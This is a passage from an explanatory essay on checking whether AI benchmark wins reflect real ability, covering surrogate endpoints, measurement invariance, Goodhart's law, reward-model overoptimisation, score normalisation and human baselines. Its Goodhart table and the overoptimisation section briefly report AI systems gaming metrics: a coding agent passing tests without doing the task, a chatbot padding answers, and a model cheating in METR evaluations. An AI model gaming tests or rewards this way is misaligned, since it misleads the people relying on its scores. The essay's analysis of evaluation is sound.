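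To apply this to AI, let S be the composite score and let Z record whether a person or an AI did the work. The evaluator scores work from both, records the outcomes, and compares them twice, once overall and once among pieces with the same score. Suppose human reports score 70 on average, and clients accept 60% of those that score 70 and 70% of those that score 80. If an AI's reports all score 80, the evaluator would expect clients to accept 70% of them. If clients accept only 50%, a score of 80 doesn't indicate the same quality in AI reports as in human ones, and the AI is doing worse work than the average person despite scoring 10 points higher.

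A correlation between higher scores and better outcomes doesn't show that raising scores improves outcomes. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from breast cancer. When drugs given before surgery eliminated all detectable cancer, patients had less than half the usual rate of relapse or death (a hazard ratio of 0.44). Yet across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on this response explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse and death. Patients with less aggressive tumours may do well on both measures whatever the treatment, and doctors may treat patients more intensively after a poor response, which narrows the difference in outcomes. Similarly, doctors who score well on a reasoning rubric may also treat patients well, even if a system that raises the score doesn't help patients.

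Some surrogates do reliably predict the outcome they stand in for. In one type of early breast cancer, treatment effects on survival without relapse explained 85% of the variation in effects on overall survival. But a surrogate can lose its value as treatments change. In advanced bowel cancer, treatment effects on the time until the disease worsened explained 98% of the variation in effects on survival in an earlier analysis, but 46% in a later and much larger one. Buyse and colleagues suggest that newer follow-up treatments weakened the link. A link between score and outcome measured on last year's AI systems could weaken in a similar way.

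Prentice thought blood pressure might be a valid surrogate for comparing drugs that lower it, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. An AI is like a drug with a new mechanism, because it may reach the same score in a different way.

Even in medicine, this check is often skipped. *Analysis Suggests Additional Evidence Necessary for Surrogate Markers Used as Endpoints* (Jordan, 2024) describes a review of 37 surrogates that American regulators accept for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, the reviewers found no published meta-analysis linking treatment effects on the surrogate to any clinical outcome.

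An outcome test covers only the chosen outcome and time span. It can also miss a real benefit when failures are rare, as they were in the Kenyan clinics. Prentice's fourth condition is even harder to establish, and Buyse and colleagues say that his criteria have not led to convincing claims of surrogacy. For a single AI win, comparing outcomes directly is usually easier than proving that the score captures everything that matters. Basketball analysts made this kind of direct comparison when they used retrodiction on teams with new players.

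### Does the score mean the same for an AI?

A test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the ability it is meant to measure. It has measurement invariance if people or systems of equal ability have the same probability of getting each score, whatever group they belong to. In symbols, P(X | θ, G) = P(X | θ), where X is the score, θ is the true ability and G is the group. A reasoning test written in difficult English isn't invariant between native speakers and recent immigrants, because it partly measures English.

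*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. The American mathematics exam AIME forbids calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A good score therefore wouldn't have shown that the language models of the time struggled with large numbers.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers accepted fairly weak evidence, such as an argument that the design reflected what users want. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but many of the papers clearly gave no evidence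 of validity.

A practical way to check for invariance is to match people and AIs on total score and then compare them question by question. If one group does far better on certain questions than the other group with the same total scores, those questions probably measure something different in each group.

In *HumanVQA*, Kang and colleagues looked at image questions that strong models answered correctly and most people got wrong, even with unlimited time. About 76% of these came from three of the source benchmarks, which supplied only 30% of all the questions. Some of the questions people missed depend on details that were probably too small to see, so people's results on them partly reflect the display.

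Comparing questions won't reveal that a model saw the whole test during training, because every question becomes easier for it and none stands out. Testing the model on new questions helps. Bean and colleagues also recommend asking the same thing in several ways, since small changes in wording can affect language models much more than people. A model that has learned a shortcut, as BERT did with word overlap, may also fail on the reworded version.

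Psychologists have formal tools for this problem, but these are hard to apply to language models. A latent factor model, for example, uses correlations between test scores to infer hidden abilities that could explain them. If people who do well in algebra also tend to do well in geometry, the method may infer a general mathematical ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that this method mostly measures size when applied to language models. Bigger models do better on nearly everything, so the main "ability" it finds is a stand-in for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model.

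Kearns proposes a statistical model in which a language model's size influences several distinct abilities, which produce its benchmark scores with some measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard, this model fitted the data better than the standard factor model after accounting for complexity. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a rival method based on scaling laws, the formulas that predict a language model's performance from its size. The method improves comparisons between language models, but the data include no human scores, so it can't yet show whether an AI's score means the same thing as a doctor's or an accountant's.

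### Was the system optimised for the score?

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018) divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score is only partly correlated with the goal, so the top scorers are partly lucky or strong in something irrelevant | A basketball team drafts players on height alone |
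| Extremal | The link between score and goal breaks down at extreme values | Longer answers are better up to a point, but a chatbot keeps making them longer |
| Causal | Score and goal share a cause, so raising the score directly doesn't help | Informative answers tend to be long, and a chatbot pads its answers without adding information |
| Adversarial | Someone deliberately games the score | A coding agent passes the tests without doing the task |

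The regressional type is the easiest to correct, because an evaluator who knows the correlation can shrink the lead accordingly, as in the earlier SAT example. It makes the real gain smaller than the measured one but normally doesn't erase it, while the extremal type can turn a measured gain into a real loss.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how this happens. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, an AI that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Having people judge the results at every step would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, to imitate its choices between pairs of answers, and then optimised a language model to score highly on a proxy.

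They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score is the reward in training. The gold reward, R, followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where

- d is the distance between the optimised model's answers and the original model's (the square root of a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence);
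- α sets how quickly the gold reward rises at first;
- β sets how strongly it bends back down.

For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, picking the best of 10 answers by proxy score gives a gold reward of 0.90, and picking the best of 1,000 gives 1.25. Picking the best of 60,000 gives only 1.16, although that answer has the highest proxy score of the three.

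Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000 and found that it still fit. This makes it much more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards. Bigger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More training comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies learned almost nothing. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to the extremal type, because optimisation produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data.

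The experiment had no human judges, so it can't show how far the gold reward itself differs from what people want. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to game the proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger ones. METR had trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol cheating, which suggests that the warning was sensible.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same curve in methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula still fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve, when GPT-4's judgements were used as the gold reward. Correcting for answer length did not remove overoptimisation and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the turning point must depend on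 how many comparisons the proxy was trained on, so a safe amount of optimisation for one proxy may be too much for another.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether heavy optimisation of a metric is useless or harmful depends on how common very large errors are in that metric. Intuitively, a search through thousands of candidates tends to find the few that the metric overrates most.

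The first thing to check about a particular system is whether its developers trained it on the score, or on something closely related, or used the score to choose the released version. If they did, the best evidence is a plot of score against outcome for successive versions, as in Chen and Han's step-by-step check of their chip layouts. If nobody has measured outcomes, a second metric that the developers did not use can help, as human ratings did with the translation system that ranked first on WMT's automatic metrics.

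A win can be real even if the system was optimised for its score. On the rising part of Gao and colleagues' curve, score and true reward improve together, and much real progress in AI has come from people trying to raise a metric.

### Recompute the total

Anyone with the component scores can check whether the ranking holds with other reasonable weights, with another kind of average, and with each component left out in turn. This check is unnecessary if one contestant leads on every component.

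The scores of AI systems on Atari video games show how much this can matter. Researchers test game-playing programs on dozens of these games, and raw points differ enormously between games, so they normalise them:

H = 100 × (agent − random)/(human − random)

where

- agent is the program's score;
- random is the score from pressing buttons at random;
- human is the score of the human baseline, originally a hired games tester.

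A program as good as the tester gets 100%, but the scale has no upper limit. The program Rainbow had a mean of about 800% across the games and a median of about 200%. A few huge scores can raise the mean that far above the median. If a program scored 50% on 56 games and 42,800% on one, its mean would also be 800%, even though it lost to the tester on every game but one.

*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) replaces the tester's scores with human world records, which were available for 58 games. Suppose random play earns 100 points on a game, the tester 1,100 and the program 2,100. The program scores 200% measured against the tester, but only 4.5% measured against a world record of 44,100. That record would be 4,400% on the old scale, which is about the median for the actual world records. Rainbow's median score fell from about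 200% to 4.2% with the change, and Rainbow beat the record on only two games.

Rainbow's 30-minute game limit put it at a disadvantage against record holders, who had played for hours, but the limit explains little of the gap. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under stricter rules, its median was 2.6% with the limit and 2.8% without it.

World records are also a very demanding baseline. Each one is the best result of many enthusiasts, and no single person holds them all. A program can fall far short of them and still play better than nearly everyone, so missing the records doesn't show that it plays badly. The tester's scores, however, are too low to support the word "superhuman". *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) reports that researchers claimed superhuman performance after programs beat this older baseline on all 57 games of the usual set. It argues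 for using world records instead, which is reasonable if the claim is about beating the best people.

The three tests Oh used on leaderboards are a convenient template. SuperGLUE's 2021 result fails all of them. DeBERTa beat people on three of eight tasks (38%), below Oh's threshold of 60%. Its average lead was 0.5 points and the standard deviation of its leads across tasks was 4.1, which gives a ratio of 0.12, below the threshold of 0.2. Removing one of the eight tasks reversed the result, whereas a stable win should hold after removing at least a fifth of the tasks.

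Adding more tasks doesn't reliably make a win less fragile. On a test with 57 subjects, wins were about as fragile with all 57 as with 7, probably because the subjects resemble one another. How errors were measured made more difference. On a forecasting leaderboard, 62% of wins were fragile when the score used the plain size of each error, and 75% when it used squared errors, which let one unusual dataset dominate. Only 16% of the benchmark papers in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

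An AI's win can persist through every recalculation of the composite metric and still be an artifact, because every version uses the same components. If a medical rubric never deducts points for useless tests, answers that list many tests will score well under almost any weights.

### Inspect the human baseline

Many papers have no human baseline. Bean and colleagues found a comparison with people in 32.4% of the papers they reviewed. In Kang and colleagues' November 2026 audit, 28 of the 49 reports with a baseline didn't state how many people took part, so a reader can't tell whether those studies were careful.

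Repeating a published human baseline can give a very different result. On one benchmark, the published human score was 95.7%, but Kang and colleagues' participants reached 82.5% at best, even though the published score used a stricter rule that required two correct answers in a row on paired questions. On another, the scores were 89.5% and 87.5%, close enough to count as a successful repeat.

The answer format also matters. People got 73.6% of one set of questions right when they chose between two answers, and 57.8% when they chose among all the original options. Most of that drop comes from guessing. If people guess at random when they don't know, and are right half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with the original ones, they knew about 47% of the answers in the first format and 44% in the second. Comparing a model's score in one format with people's score in the other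 would be close to meaningless.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, but its questions about human baselines apply much more widely. They cover who the people were, how the researchers recruited them and got them to perform at their best, how well they did, and how their test differed from the AI's. The paper also cites a 2025 paper by K. Wei and others on a common fault, reporting that a model scored "above human average" without clearly defining how expert the humans were.

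For image questions, Kang and colleagues recommend giving people the same items, options and scoring as the AI, showing them the question first, and letting them take their time. If an item depends on small details, people should be able to zoom in. Publishing the spread of human scores also helps. A reader who saw only the average from Mercor's study would badly underestimate what the best accountants could do.

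The right human baseline depends on the decision. A company choosing a translator can compare the AI with an agency's ordinary work, but a claim that AI has surpassed human ability requires comparison with the best people working under good conditions. Even a perfect baseline can't show that a higher score means a better result. Competent people laid out the BlackParrot chip, and they ranked low on proxy cost because the metric was flawed.

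### When nobody can measure the outcome

Sometimes the outcome is decades away, too rare to count or impossible to separate from other influences. Medical regulators face this regularly and grade the indirect evidence. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* describes three levels of evidence that a surrogate measure can stand in for the outcome. The weakest is a plausible biological reason for the surrogate to matter. The next is a consistent association between the surrogate and the outcome. The strongest is evidence from randomised trials that treatments which improve the surrogate also improve the outcome.

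On this scale, trial evidence supported 11 of the 37 surrogates in 18 British appraisals of cancer treatments, and observational studies supported 7. Another 12 rested on clinical opinion, and 7 had no supporting evidence. Few AI scores would have stronger support. The reasoning rubrics for doctors are mostly at the lowest level, because a well-argued diagnosis plausibly helps patients but nobody has shown that raising the score does.

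With moderate effort, an evaluator can often get stronger evidence than plausibility. One option is to measure something closer to the outcome, as Chen and Han did when they used a 12-minute routing plan to predict a chip's final timing. Another is to have the people who will use the result choose blind, as Google engineers did when they ranked layouts of their own chip blocks.

Following up a random sample of the work is also possible more often than it seems, but small samples can detect only large differences. If about half the work succeeds, comparing 100 pieces from people with 100 from an AI gives a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points on the difference in success rates. With 400 of each, the margin is about 7 points.

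If none of these checks is possible, an accurate claim can cover only performance on the test. Oh suggests wording such as "ranks first on this benchmark", along with the share of tasks won and the size of the lead.
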